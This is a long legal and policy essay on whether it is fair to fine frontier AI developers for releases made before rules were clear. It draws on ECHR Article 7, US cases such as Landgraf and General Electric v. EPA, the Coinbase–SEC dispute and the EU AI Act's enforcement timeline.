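# Fairness of penalising AI deployments made before the rules were clear

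## Four ways a rule can be unclear when a model is released

Since 2022, companies have released frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in countries where the law on such models was missing, unsettled or not yet enforceable. Legislators and regulators have since filled some of those gaps, and must now decide whether to punish developers for what they did before the rules were clear. The argument against punishing them rests on an old principle that people must be able to know the law before the state punishes them under it. The argument for punishing them is practical. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it (the pacing problem), so a regulator who is allowed to punish only breaches of settled rules may always act too late.

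Suppose a developer releases a model in January. In April a regulator publishes guidance that developers should test, before any release, how much a model helps computer hackers. The developer ran no such test. In December the regulator considers a fine for the January release.

Whether that fine would be fair depends mostly on what the law was in January, which the story leaves out. There are four possibilities, and an argument that settles whether the fine is fair in one case may not help in the others.

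### What the law was in January

The simplest possibility is that nothing required the test until April or later. A fine in December would then be a retroactive penalty, meaning a penalty for conduct that no applicable rule punished when it took place. Under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, no court may convict anyone for an act that was not an offence at the time, or impose a heavier penalty than the one then applicable. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), written by the Court's staff, describes this ban as unconditional, and states may not suspend it even in wartime.

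The US Constitution also forbids retroactive penal laws outright. For other statutes, American judges presume that a new law does not attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly meant it to. The US Supreme Court explained this presumption in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), reasoning that people should have a chance to know the law and act on it, and that a legislature under political pressure may use retroactive laws to take revenge on unpopular groups. The Court conceded that retroactive civil laws can also have respectable purposes, such as stopping people from dodging a new statute just before it passes. A developer that rushes out a model before a vote would be an obvious target for such a law.

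In every other version of the story, some law was already in force in January. People then dispute whether there was fair notice, the requirement that a person could have known beforehand that the conduct was punishable.

The duty may have existed in January before anyone could enforce it. This happened under the EU's AI Act, which sets obligations for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and fit into many products. Providers of the most advanced models had to meet theirs, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, from 2 August 2025. They could not be fined until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's help page for the Act. In between, Commission officials held "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies.

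A fine for a breach during that year would not punish lawful conduct, so it would narrowly avoid being retroactive in the strict sense. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar gap in *Landgraf*, where the harassment was already unlawful when it happened but the statute offered the victim no damages. Congress added damages while the appeal was pending, and the Court refused to apply them to the employer. The European case for a fine is stronger, because the published text of the AI Act had contained the fine since 2024. A developer can still answer that the relevant penalty under Article 7 is the one "applicable" at the time, and that a fine nobody had the power to impose was not applicable. The developer may also plead a legitimate expectation, meaning that it relied on an authority's assurance and the law protects that reliance if the authority changes its mind.

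A rule may also be in force at release but have an unclear meaning. For example, a statute might already have required developers to take "appropriate measures" against serious risks, with the April guidance setting out what the regulator thinks that phrase includes. Because the rule is older than the release, applying it is not formally retroactive, but it will feel retroactive to the developer. Legal philosophers tend to count clarity among the requirements of the rule of law because vague norms can leave people "at the mercy of official discretion", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016).

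The European Court of Human Rights is more tolerant of vagueness. It accepts that many laws have to be vague to keep pace with changing circumstances, and it allows doubt at the edges of a rule as long as the rule is clear in the large majority of cases. It has also held that when a legislature later rewords a rule in more detail, this does not mean the conduct was lawful before. The same reasoning seems to cover the April guidance. It is less clear how far the court's approach helps a regulator of frontier models, because the test assumes that most cases are ordinary and only a few are doubtful, and in the first years of a technology there may be hardly any ordinary cases.

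A rule can also be unclear because a general law, such as one on privacy or consumer deception, already covered the release but no authority had ever applied it to an AI model. Applying it for the first time is not retroactive, because the scope of the law has not changed. The European Court of Human Rights does not treat a lack of precedents as decisive, and it generally considers a first interpretation foreseeable if it fits the essence of the offence. It usually doesn't help a defendant that the authorities left others alone. But the Court has also found against states whose judges extended an offence by analogy, or convicted someone under case law that was settled only after the act. The dispute is therefore about whether the regulator has interpreted the existing law or in effect created a new one.

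A recent European case involves both a general law and a specific one. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of the platform X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images linked to X's AI tool Grok appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports both this investigation and a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent, which was to apply only from 2 December. The later ban does not settle whether the platform law already covered the problem in January.

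### Fines, orders and compensation

So far the regulator has considered only a fine. A penalty, usually a fine, is meant to punish a past breach and deter future ones. A corrective order is a binding instruction to change future conduct, without a fine for past conduct. Compensation is money the wrongdoer pays to the people it harmed to cover their loss.

An order raises the least difficulty. An injunction operates on the future, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it, so a judge who applies a new law when granting one is not applying it retroactively. If the regulator told the developer in December to run the hacking test before its next release, the developer could hardly complain of surprise. But orders can still hurt. The European Commission may require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost a company that depends on a single model far more than a fine. European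 human rights law offers limited protection against this, because the protection depends more on a measure's purpose than on its severity, and severity alone does not turn a preventive measure into a penalty.

Compensation looks backward, so the U.S. Supreme Court treated it as retroactive in *Landgraf*. But the justices thought the fairness objection was weaker than it is for punitive damages, which share "key characteristics of criminal sanctions". If the developer does not compensate the person it harmed, that person bears the loss, even though they had no better notice of the law than the developer did.

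Penalties go to the state, so a regulator who forgoes one usually leaves no victim out of pocket. A penalty also carries blame. The European Court of Human Rights requires some element of personal fault before a state may impose one, and ties that fault to foreseeability. It makes little sense to blame a person for breaking a rule they could not have known. The objection that the law was unclear is therefore strongest against penalties.

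This guarantee can apply to a regulator's fine as well as to criminal punishment, because the European Court of Human Rights looks beyond a measure's label when deciding whether it is a penalty. The court considers the measure's nature, aim and severity, and the procedure behind it. It has treated administrative fines for market manipulation and illegal building as penalties, but not a tax reassessment or the loss of a licence to act as a liquidator. The EU is not itself a party to the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same guarantee.

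Fines under the AI Act probably belong in the same category as the fine for market manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, they can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they must be "dissuasive". They also require intention or negligence, so the clarity of a rule matters under the Act itself as well as outside it. A developer that could not have worked out what a duty meant can argue that it was not negligent. That argument is not available if the developer ignores a specific measure the Commission has requested, which is a separate ground for a fine.

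### Who enforces

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. National data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018 and was not written with chatbots in mind. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but for a first breach it can usually obtain only an order, not a fine. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce state consumer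 protection law, and California's also enforces a recent statute on frontier AI.

The way a rule is unclear tends to depend on who enforces it. A developer facing the AI Office will argue about new duties, their wording and the year without fines. One facing a privacy authority or the Federal Trade Commission would naturally complain that an old law is being applied in an unexpected way.

### Release and continued operation

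The regulator in the story wants to fine the developer for January, but the developer probably kept offering the model after that. If it runs the model on its own servers and sells access, it was still offering the model in May, when it already had the April guidance, and in November. A fine for those months would punish different conduct, by a developer that knew more. Guidance is only the regulator's view of the law, and a court may reject it, but after April the developer could no longer claim to be surprised by that view.

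Which date counts depends on what the rule regulates. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf* decision, Justice Scalia, joined by two other justices, argued that courts should identify the activity a statute regulates and apply the statute only to such activity after it takes effect. A duty to test a model before release applies to a single day, but a duty to keep risks under control while the model is on offer applies to every day of operation. Under the AI Act, the duration of an infringement also affects the size of the fine.

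However, continued operation does not allow a regulator to apply a later rule back to January. The European Court of Human Rights has allowed states to treat a series of acts as one continuing offence and judge it by the law in force at the end, provided the earlier acts were already punishable under the older law. The Court found a violation where a defendant could not have foreseen that treatment and received a heavier sentence because of it. If no rule covered the January release, the regulator may penalise only operation from the day a rule began to apply, and it seems fair to give the developer some time after that to comply.

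A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, so it can change little about the release once a rule becomes clear. Whether it is fair to penalise that developer therefore depends almost entirely on how clear the rule was on the day of release.

### Where the four positions part

There are four competing positions on the December fine. The strictest is that the regulator should impose no penalty unless a clear rule already forbade the conduct in January. Others hold that companies had enough warning from their existing duties to protect personal data, deal honestly with customers and guard against foreseeable harm. Defenders of later penalties argue that if law always trails technology, known as the pacing problem, a promise never to punish early conduct rewards whoever moves first. The fourth position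 is a bargain in which the regulator does not penalise past conduct, and in exchange developers come forward early, report their own incidents and cooperate.

Someone can consistently hold different positions for different states of the law, opposing any penalty where no rule existed but insisting on one where an old law plainly applied. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to read the law as it stood in January, since lawyers can differ on whether a rule was vague or clear.

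People also disagree about who should bear the risk when a rule is unclear. The European Court of Human Rights expects professionals to take special care, including legal advice, in judging the risks of their work, and it held even a supermarket manager to that standard. A frontier developer can afford more lawyers, but they cannot look up a rule that has not been written. People also differ on whether a regulator's silence amounts to a promise. They disagree, too, about how developers would respond to the prospect of a penalty, which may lead them to consult the regulator or to write little down and volunteer nothing. Those who agree that the January release deserved some response can still disagree over whether it should be a fine or an order.

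## The case for no penalty without a clear prior rule

Those who oppose the December fine outright claim only that the state may not punish a developer for skipping a test unless the developer could have known beforehand that the law required it. They can still accept that any careful engineer would have run the test in January, and that the developer deserves to lose customers or to compensate the people it hurt.

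### Why the rule has to come first

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Evelate's *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists them: Rex decides every issue ad hoc, keeps his rules from the people they bind, abuses retroactive legislation, writes rules nobody can understand, contradicts himself, demands the impossible, changes the rules too often for anyone to plan by them, and does not administer the rules as announced. Fuller thought Rex had made no law at all, rather than bad law, because law directs people by giving them rules to follow, and nobody can follow a rule that does not exist yet.

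Fuller also saw a bargain between government and citizens. The government tells citizens which rules to follow and assures them that it will judge them by those rules, and their duty to obey depends partly on that assurance. A developer that pays lawyers to read the statute and engineers to follow their advice gets little for its money if the regulator can choose a different standard afterwards.

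A separate argument, which doesn't require any sympathy for the developer, is that vague rules let officials choose whom to penalise. Suppose six companies released models that winter without the hacking test. A duty to take "appropriate measures" might catch all six or none. The regulator could pursue the company with the most dangerous model or the one whose chief executive had annoyed a minister, and outsiders would struggle to tell why it had made its choice. Governments also buy AI systems, which gives them more reasons than usual to favour one company over another.

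Fuller allowed exceptions to the ban on retroactive law. Ius et Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* notes that he thought such a law could be "indispensable" as a cure. In his example, a statute makes marriages valid only if the certificate carries a state stamp. The state's printing press breaks down, couples marry without the stamp, and the legislature later declares their marriages valid. That law gives people what they reasonably thought they already had, whereas a retroactive fine takes something away from a person who relied on the law as it stood.

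In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) discussed a German woman who had denounced her husband to the Nazi authorities for insulting Hitler. He said he would have preferred a retroactive criminal statute for such informers, partly because it would mark a sharp break with the past. He therefore saw a place for retroactive punishment when a legal system had collapsed. A legislature that has not yet regulated AI faces a much more ordinary problem, and punishing a developer for it makes the developer bear the consequences of the legislature's delay.

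### The European rule

The EU's counterpart to Article 7 of the Convention is Article 49 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the European Commission when it fines a developer. Article 49 also explicitly bars penalties that are disproportionate to the offence.

Both articles concern criminal offences, and the EU does not classify fines under the AI Act as criminal. The European Court of Human Rights explained why it looks beyond such labels in *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case brought by Dutch conscripts whom the army had punished under disciplinary rules. The judges reasoned that a state could escape its obligations too easily if it only had to call an offence disciplinary. They therefore looked at three things, now known as the Engel criteria:

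- how national law classifies the offence
- the nature of the offence
- how severe a penalty the person risked

The European Court of Human Rights regards the nature of the offence as the most important of these and applies the same test under Article 7.

The AI Act's fines would probably count as criminal under the European Convention on Human Rights, whatever their label, because they exist to punish and deter. The European Court of Human Rights judges severity by the maximum fine the company risked. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million, and one with less than €500 million still risks up to €15 million. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the Court treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), it did the same with a tax surcharge of about €300.

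This classification would restrict what the AI Office could do, though it would not make the office a criminal court. The ban on punishing by analogy, for example, covers penalties as well as offences. Turkish courts sentenced a publisher to prison under a provision written for editors-in-chief, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. By the same logic, the Commission could not impose a fine on a model's developer if the legislature had reserved that fine for companies using the model.

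Vagueness can also defeat a penalty, although the Court generally tolerates it. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), Estonian courts had convicted a privatisation official of causing significant damage, partly because his decisions had put state assets at risk. The Court found the criteria too vague. In *Žaja v. Croatia* (2016), it found a violation because authorities had interpreted an ambiguous provision in different ways. A developer penalised for failing to reduce "systemic risk" could cite *Liivik* and argue that its regulator, too, is treating an uncertain danger as if it were harm. The comparison is limited, because the AI Act explicitly regulates risk, while the Estonian offence required damage.

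The Convention gives less protection against late enforcement. A legislature may extend the time limit for pursuing an old breach, but only if the original limit has not run out. A developer therefore can't count on a January release of unclear legality becoming safe from challenge on the date its lawyers first calculated.

If the law becomes milder before the final judgment, the defendant gets the benefit. Article 49 expressly includes this right, and the European Court of Human Rights read it into Article 7 in *Scoppola v. Italy (no. 2)* (2009). The Italian courts had imposed a life sentence, although a more lenient law in force for part of the proceedings allowed thirty years. The Court saw no justification for imposing a penalty that the state now considered excessive. It has since extended the principle to changes in how an offence is defined. If the EU cut the 3% maximum to 1% while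 the Commission was still investigating the January release, the lower maximum should apply.

The reason the law changed also matters, though. Denmark convicted a man of entering a conflict zone, although it had lifted the ban on entering that zone by the time of his trial. In *Mørck Jensen v. Denmark* (2022), the Court let the conviction stand because Denmark had lifted the ban when conditions in the zone changed and had not reconsidered his guilt. A developer could benefit if legislators dropped the hacking test because they considered it an excessive burden. Its claim would be weaker if they dropped the test because better defences had since reduced the danger.

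These protections may apply less strictly to company fines. In *Jussila*, the Court said that tax surcharges lie outside the "hard core" of criminal law and that criminal guarantees need not apply to them in full. But that case concerned the right to an oral hearing, which courts can adjust to the stakes, and it is hard to see how a ban on retroactive punishment could be partial. Even if a judge held that the fine was not criminal, the EU's principle of legal certainty would still require the law to be clear and its application foreseeable to those it binds.

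### The American rule

The US Constitution offers similar but narrower protection through its ban on "ex post facto" laws. The Supreme Court narrowed the ban in *Calder v. Bull* (1798), a dispute over a will in which Connecticut's legislature had ordered a new hearing. Justice Samuel Chase distinguished ex post facto laws from other retroactive laws, which, as Ius et Iustitium explains, may be unwise but are not forbidden. The ban applies mainly to penal laws, and American courts defer to a legislature that calls a penalty civil unless there is very strong proof that it is criminal punishment. A developer facing a civil fine in California would therefore get less help from this clause than one facing the AI Office would from Article 7.

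*Landgraf* covers some of what the clause leaves out. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to apply a new damages provision to an employer for past harassment. Courts must first ask whether Congress clearly said that a statute applies to past events. If it did not, they ask whether applying the statute would take away rights a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. The new damages would have increased the employer's liability, so the presumption against retroactivity applied.

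*Landgraf* gives developers more protection from a statute that is unclear about whether it applies retroactively than from one that the legislature has clearly made retroactive. However, the Court warned that retroactive punitive damages would raise "a serious constitutional question", which it left open.

None of this helps when an agency interprets an old statute in an unexpected way. Companies then rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which includes fair notice. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave the most generous statement of fair notice in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). General Electric drained toxic chemicals called PCBs from old electrical transformers, rinsed the transformers with solvent and distilled the used solvent to recycle some of it. The Environmental Protection Agency said its rules did not allow the distillation step and fined the company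 $25,000.

The judges accepted the agency's interpretation of its rules as permissible but cancelled the fine. They held that a company acting in good faith must be able to identify the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's other public statements. These rules were so unclear that different parts of the agency had disagreed about them.

Deciding the case this way removes a common objection to the strict position, that it lets companies dictate what the law means. The agency lost one fine but kept its interpretation, and every company had notice of it from then on. If a court treated the December case the same way, it could hold that "appropriate measures" had always included the hacking test and still bar the regulator from fining the developer for January.

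In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), drug company sales representatives sued for overtime pay. Their employer said they were "outside salesmen", whom the law exempts from overtime. The Department of Labor had left this practice alone for decades and then, in court filings that began in 2009, supported the workers. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, five to four. It refused to defer to the department's new interpretation, because doing so would have exposed the company to huge liability for conduct long before the department announced that interpretation. The majority thought it unfair to make companies guess an agency's views in advance.

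The majority also inferred from the department's long inaction that it had probably seen nothing unlawful in the practice. European judges are more sceptical of such arguments, although the European Court of Human Rights accepts that long toleration may in some circumstances amount to decriminalisation. An AI developer would find it hard to use *Christopher* this way, because a regulator that has said nothing about a two-year-old technology may not have formed a view. The case also concerned deference to the department's interpretation, not due process, so a court that reached the same interpretation independently could still have ordered the company to pay.

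Three days later the Court decided *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission polices indecency on American television. Its 2001 guidance gave weight to whether a broadcast dwelt on or repeated offensive material. In 2004 the commission announced that a single swear word could make a broadcast indecent. It then applied the new approach to earlier broadcasts, including two awards shows on Fox in which celebrities swore and an ABC drama that showed a woman's naked buttocks for about seven seconds. It fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million.

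The Court set aside the orders against both networks without dissent. It explained that companies must know what the law requires so that they can act accordingly, and that precise rules keep officials from enforcing the law arbitrarily. The government pointed to a 1960 statement that televised nudity might be indecent, but the Court found that one isolated remark was not enough notice for a fine of that size.

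The commission had not fined Fox and had promised not to hold the broadcasts against it later. This was forbearance, a regulator's choice not to penalise a breach it could penalise. It did not satisfy the justices, because the commission could still change its mind and its finding had already damaged Fox's reputation. A developer could make the same complaint if the regulator declared the January release unlawful but waived the fine.

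*Fox* is strong authority where a regulator has reversed its position, but weaker where the regulator has never taken one, as in most disputes over AI. The broadcasters could point to published guidance indicating that they were safe, while the developer in January had no guidance to rely on.

### Coinbase and rules made through lawsuits

Cryptocurrency companies spent years arguing over whether regulators could penalise them without first saying how existing rules applied to digital tokens. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, requires those who issue and trade securities to register and disclose information. Under the Supreme Court's 1946 *Howey* test, an arrangement is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Judges have applied the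 test to payphone leases and life insurance contracts, but it was not obvious which digital tokens it covered.

In 2017 an SEC report found that the tokens of The DAO, an online investment scheme, were securities and warned that others might be too, depending on the facts. In 2018 a senior SEC official said that a digital asset "all by itself is not a security". The agency's chair, Gary Gensler, told Congress in May 2021 that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at the SEC or its sister agency, and that August he said there was "a lot of clarity".

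Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, petitioned the SEC in July 2022 to write rules on when digital assets count as securities. In June 2023, before answering, the SEC sued Coinbase for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. It rejected the petition that December in a single paragraph.

Coinbase challenged the refusal in the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, and won in part in January 2025. In *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Ambro (2025) wrote for the court that the agency's explanation was inadequate and ordered a better one, but he declined to order the agency to make rules. American agencies may develop policy case by case, and a company that believes it lacked fair notice can raise that as a defence when the agency sues it. However, an agency may not use a lawsuit to create and retroactively enforce a rule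 that departs significantly from its past practice.

Ambro also rejected Coinbase's version of the fair notice argument. He pointed out that individual officials do not speak for the agency, and that Coinbase had told its own investors so in 2021. The 2017 report, which was official, had warned the industry that securities law might apply. Coinbase replied that everyone knew the law could apply to some tokens and that it needed to know how. The court thought an agency did not have to list every application in advance, but it accepted that applying the test to a particular token might still be a surprise.

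Judge Stephanos Bibas's concurring opinion is one of the fullest judicial statements of the strict position. He considered the SEC's nominally civil fines criminal in function because they went beyond compensating victims to punish and deter. A penalty cannot deter people who don't know what the law forbids, and they cannot fairly be blamed for breaking it. He concluded that courts must bar penalties that were not reasonably foreseeable, though they might still allow compensation.

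Much of Bibas's opinion lists ways a careful company could have gone wrong. The SEC sued Coinbase and Binance one day apart. Of the tokens both exchanges listed, it named six as securities only in the Coinbase suit and three only in the Binance suit. Some brokers accepted Gensler's invitation to register, then learned that they could deal only in Bitcoin and Ether. Coinbase had screened tokens with a questionnaire based on *Howey*, and the SEC cited the questionnaire as proof that Coinbase knew the law. Bibas asked why anyone would try to comply if this was the reward. An AI developer's lawyers might likewise ask why it should write down a safety policy that could be used against it.

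The two judges differed mainly over how specific a warning must be. Ambro asked whether the industry knew that securities law might apply to digital assets, and it did. Bibas asked whether a company could work out which assets the SEC meant, and he thought it often could not. They would differ in the same way on the AI Act. A developer knows that it must assess and reduce systemic risks, so on Ambro's approach it has notice of the general duty, but it may still not know whether that duty includes the hacking test. Bibas's question seems better for a fine, because a company can only be at fault for what it did about a particular model. The general warning that Ambro accepted is probably enough for an order to register or to run a test in future.

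No court decided whether Coinbase itself had fair notice. In March 2024 the judge in the SEC's lawsuit granted only part of Coinbase's request to end the case early, and she thought the transactions fitted comfortably within a test that courts had used for nearly eighty years. In January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to appeal before trial, according to Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift*. Donald Trump took office later that month, and Weiss and Schwartz (2025) counted the SEC's agreement to drop the case among a series of wins for the industry under him. The SEC (2025) attributed the dismissal to the pending work of its new Crypto Task Force and did not concede that its claims had been wrong.

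The crypto company Ripple argued in court that securities law had been too unclear to give it fair notice. In 2023 a federal judge in New York rejected that argument for Ripple's direct sales of tokens to institutional investors, and ruled that those sales broke the law. She thought the *Howey* test clear enough, and held that the SEC did not have to warn each company individually. She also ruled that Ripple's sales on public exchanges did not break securities law. Ripple later received a penalty of about $125 million, which stood after both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, as the SEC's *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen* (2025) records.

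The SEC eventually published an interpretation in March 2026 that sorted crypto assets into five categories, according to Quinn Emanuel's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*, and in August it proposed formal rules. These would include a conditional safe harbour, a legal guarantee for those who meet stated conditions, which freewritings.law (2026) describes as a way for an issuer to separate a token from the investment contract under which it was sold. PYMNTS's *Crypto Lost Its Clarity. Here’s How Industry and Government Are Rebuilding* (2026) reports that a bill to settle the industry's legal status failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September, and that regulators went ahead without it.

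This sequence supports Bibas on one point, because an agency that could publish a five-part classification about fourteen months after setting up a task force could probably have said more before it sued. But the new leadership also wanted a friendlier policy. The previous leadership might have answered the same question by declaring nearly every token a security, so clearer rules would have given Coinbase notice but might still have prohibited what it was doing.

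### Large companies and early movers

Frontier developers may not need this protection. Fuller's citizen is one person facing a king, while a developer may have more lawyers than its regulator. The law already takes some account of this. Judges expect professionals to take advice, and, as Ambro noted, American courts accept less precise rules in civil cases than in criminal ones because the consequences are less severe.

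However, expert advice is much less useful for predicting a rule that officials have not yet settled than for understanding a complicated one. In *Pessino v. France* (2006), a property developer kept building after a court had suspended his permit, and French judges convicted him although no earlier decision had clearly treated this as a crime. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, since even a professional with good lawyers could hardly have predicted the new approach.

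The argument about official power also does not weaken as the defendant gets richer. Large technology companies are conspicuous and often unpopular, which makes them tempting targets. Once regulators establish a principle against a large developer, they will apply it to smaller ones, which can't afford to ask a law firm about every ambiguity. It seems reasonable to expect a large company to do more legal research than a small one, but to give both the same protection if that research finds no clear rule.

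Early movers pose a harder problem, because a rule against surprise penalties lets companies keep what they earn while enforcement is light. By Bibas's account, thousands of token offerings went ahead in such a period, and the crypto market grew to $3 trillion before prices collapsed and the exchange FTX turned out to be a fraud. Defenders reply that the state can end the period at any time by publishing a rule or an interpretation, and that *General Electric* shows how easily it can do so. This reply is less convincing for AI than it was for the electrical transformers in that case. Developers replace their models within months, so an interpretation that applies only to the future may arrive after they have earned most of a model's revenue.

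Companies can also influence how long the rules stay unclear. A developer might lobby against a precise statute, get a vague one, and then plead vagueness. Lobbying is lawful, and punishing a company for it indirectly would be worse than letting it keep the benefit. But the strict position doesn't have to treat all companies alike. The test in *General Electric* protects a company acting in good faith. Coinbase had asked for rules eleven months before the SEC sued it. A developer that asked its regulator about the hacking test and got no answer has a good claim to be spared the December fine, while one that avoided asking because it suspected the answer can argue only that nobody had told it.

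## The case that existing duties gave enough warning

A company that releases a frontier model already has plenty of law to follow, unlike the subjects of Fuller's King Rex, who had no law they could use. It must deal honestly with customers, keep their data secure, have a lawful reason for processing personal information and, in most countries, take reasonable care not to injure people. None of these duties contains an exception for new technology. Italy's privacy authority, for instance, relied on ordinary data protection law when it fined OpenAI over ChatGPT.

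On this view, the regulator's April guidance changed little. Suppose a statute already required "appropriate measures" against serious risks, and the developer's engineers had seen earlier models help hackers. The developer then knew in January what the danger was and that the law expected it to act. It lacked only an official's confirmation that appropriate measures included a test. People in other trades rarely get such confirmation either; builders, for example, aren't given a list of every way scaffolding might collapse.

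The US Supreme Court gave the moral argument for this position in *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952). A haulage company had sent a truck of carbon bisulphide, a highly flammable liquid, through the Holland Tunnel to New York, and the load exploded in the tunnel, injuring about sixty people. Federal regulations required drivers of such loads to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable", and the company argued that nobody could tell what that meant. The Court let the prosecution go ahead because it thought it fair that anyone who "deliberately goes perilously close to an area of proscribed conduct" should bear the risk of crossing the line.

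But the Court also required the government to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route, or had wilfully failed to look for one. That condition is a large part of what makes a vague rule fair. A developer that knew how to run the hacking test and skipped it to meet a launch date closely resembles the haulage company, but a developer that released its model before anyone had devised such a test does not.

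### Why legislators write broad standards

Legislators could avoid this dispute by writing detailed rules, but they often choose not to. The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained why in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes the two by when officials work out what the law requires. A rule against driving faster than 55 miles an hour settles this in advance, while a standard against driving at "an excessive speed" leaves it to a judge afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and apply. The extra work is worthwhile for something as common as driving, because millions of people will use the answer, but it makes less sense for conduct that only a handful of companies engage in and that changes with every product.

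Frontier AI is close to that description. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that developers must evaluate models under a particular protocol. The rule gives developers more certainty and is easier to enforce, but it can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. If a legislature had fixed the details of a hacking test in 2024, developers might now have to run a test that is trivial for every new model and doesn't cover the dangerous abilities.

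Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They acknowledge that this rests on several assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them, and that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. They say that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

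The assumption about uncertainty matters most for penalties, and it is ambiguous. A company worth hundreds of billions can certainly survive an unexpected fine, but that doesn't show it had any warning. Its ability to pay is a reason to let it bear a cost, which is closer to an argument for compensation than for blame.

Their proposal also calls for regulators and outside experts to closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and for governments to urgently hire people able to do this. Under such a system, an official might well have asked about the hacking test before January. A regulator that publishes a principle, supervises nobody and then issues a fine has used the discretion the proposal gives it without the supervision that would have warned companies.

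The British legal scholar Julia Black argues in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) that companies won't take principles seriously unless someone enforces them. She also argues that too much enforcement destroys principles-based regulation, because companies that fear punishment for honest misjudgements will demand detailed rules. This suggests that regulators should save early penalties for conduct that few careful developers would defend, at least until they have explained how they interpret the principles.

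### What professionals must foresee

*Cantoni v. France* (1996), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, is the main European authority on how much of the law a business must work out for itself. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket in Sens. In 1988 local pharmacists had him prosecuted for selling products including vitamin C, medical alcohol, hydrogen peroxide and mineral supplements. Only pharmacists could sell medicines, which French law defined partly as substances "presented for treating or preventing disease". A court fined him 10,000 francs. He argued that no shopkeeper could tell from this definition whether a vitamin tablet was a medicine.

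Cantoni had good evidence that the law was unclear. The appeal court in Angers had treated vitamin C as a medicine in May 1988 and taken the opposite view the following January. Most of the lower courts that had considered hydrogen peroxide thought it was a hygiene product, not a medicine. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the Court did, agreed with Cantoni by fifteen votes to nine.

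The Court nevertheless ruled against him unanimously. France had argued that a list of medicines was impracticable because there were thousands of products and their number changed almost daily. Legislators make much the same argument about AI. The judges said it was not for them to choose between a list and a definition. The decisive fact for them was that the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, had not upheld a single decision since at least 1957 that a product of this type was not a medicine. They concluded that, with proper advice, Cantoni should have realised that he ran "a real risk of prosecution".

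*Cantoni* helps a regulator of AI because it requires only that the defendant could see a serious risk. A developer whose lawyers advise that a release might well be unlawful has been warned, even if other lawyers disagree. But Cantoni's lawyers could have found three decades of consistent rulings from the top court, while the developer's lawyers in January would have found nothing on hacking tests. The European Court of Human Rights tied the risk in *Cantoni* to that line of cases, and inferring the same risk from the bare wording of a new statute would extend the decision considerably.

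Expertise does not always make a penalty foreseeable either. In 2004 the same court ruled for an Italian magistrate who had been disciplined for joining a Masonic lodge, because the majority found the law too unclear even for him. Five dissenting judges, Bonello, Strážnická and colleagues (2004), in *Case of Maestri v. Italy*, objected that a magistrate "presumed to be versed in the law" should have known what would follow. The case concerned freedom of association, so it is not a direct authority on Article 7, but few defendants are probably better equipped to take legal advice than a magistrate.

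A company may also take advice that turns out to be wrong, as a group of Austrian freight forwarders did in *Schenker* (2013), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. They had agreed prices among themselves for years. An Austrian court had classified their arrangement as a minor cartel, which Austrian law allowed, and their law firm took the same view. EU competition law prohibited it anyway. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the judges, suggested that a company might escape a fine under strict conditions if it had relied in good faith on expert advice.

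The judges were less forgiving and held that neither a lawyer's mistaken advice nor a national authority's decision protects a company from a fine. A company acts intentionally or negligently if it cannot have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law. It can plead a legitimate expectation only if it received precise assurances from an authority with the power to give them.

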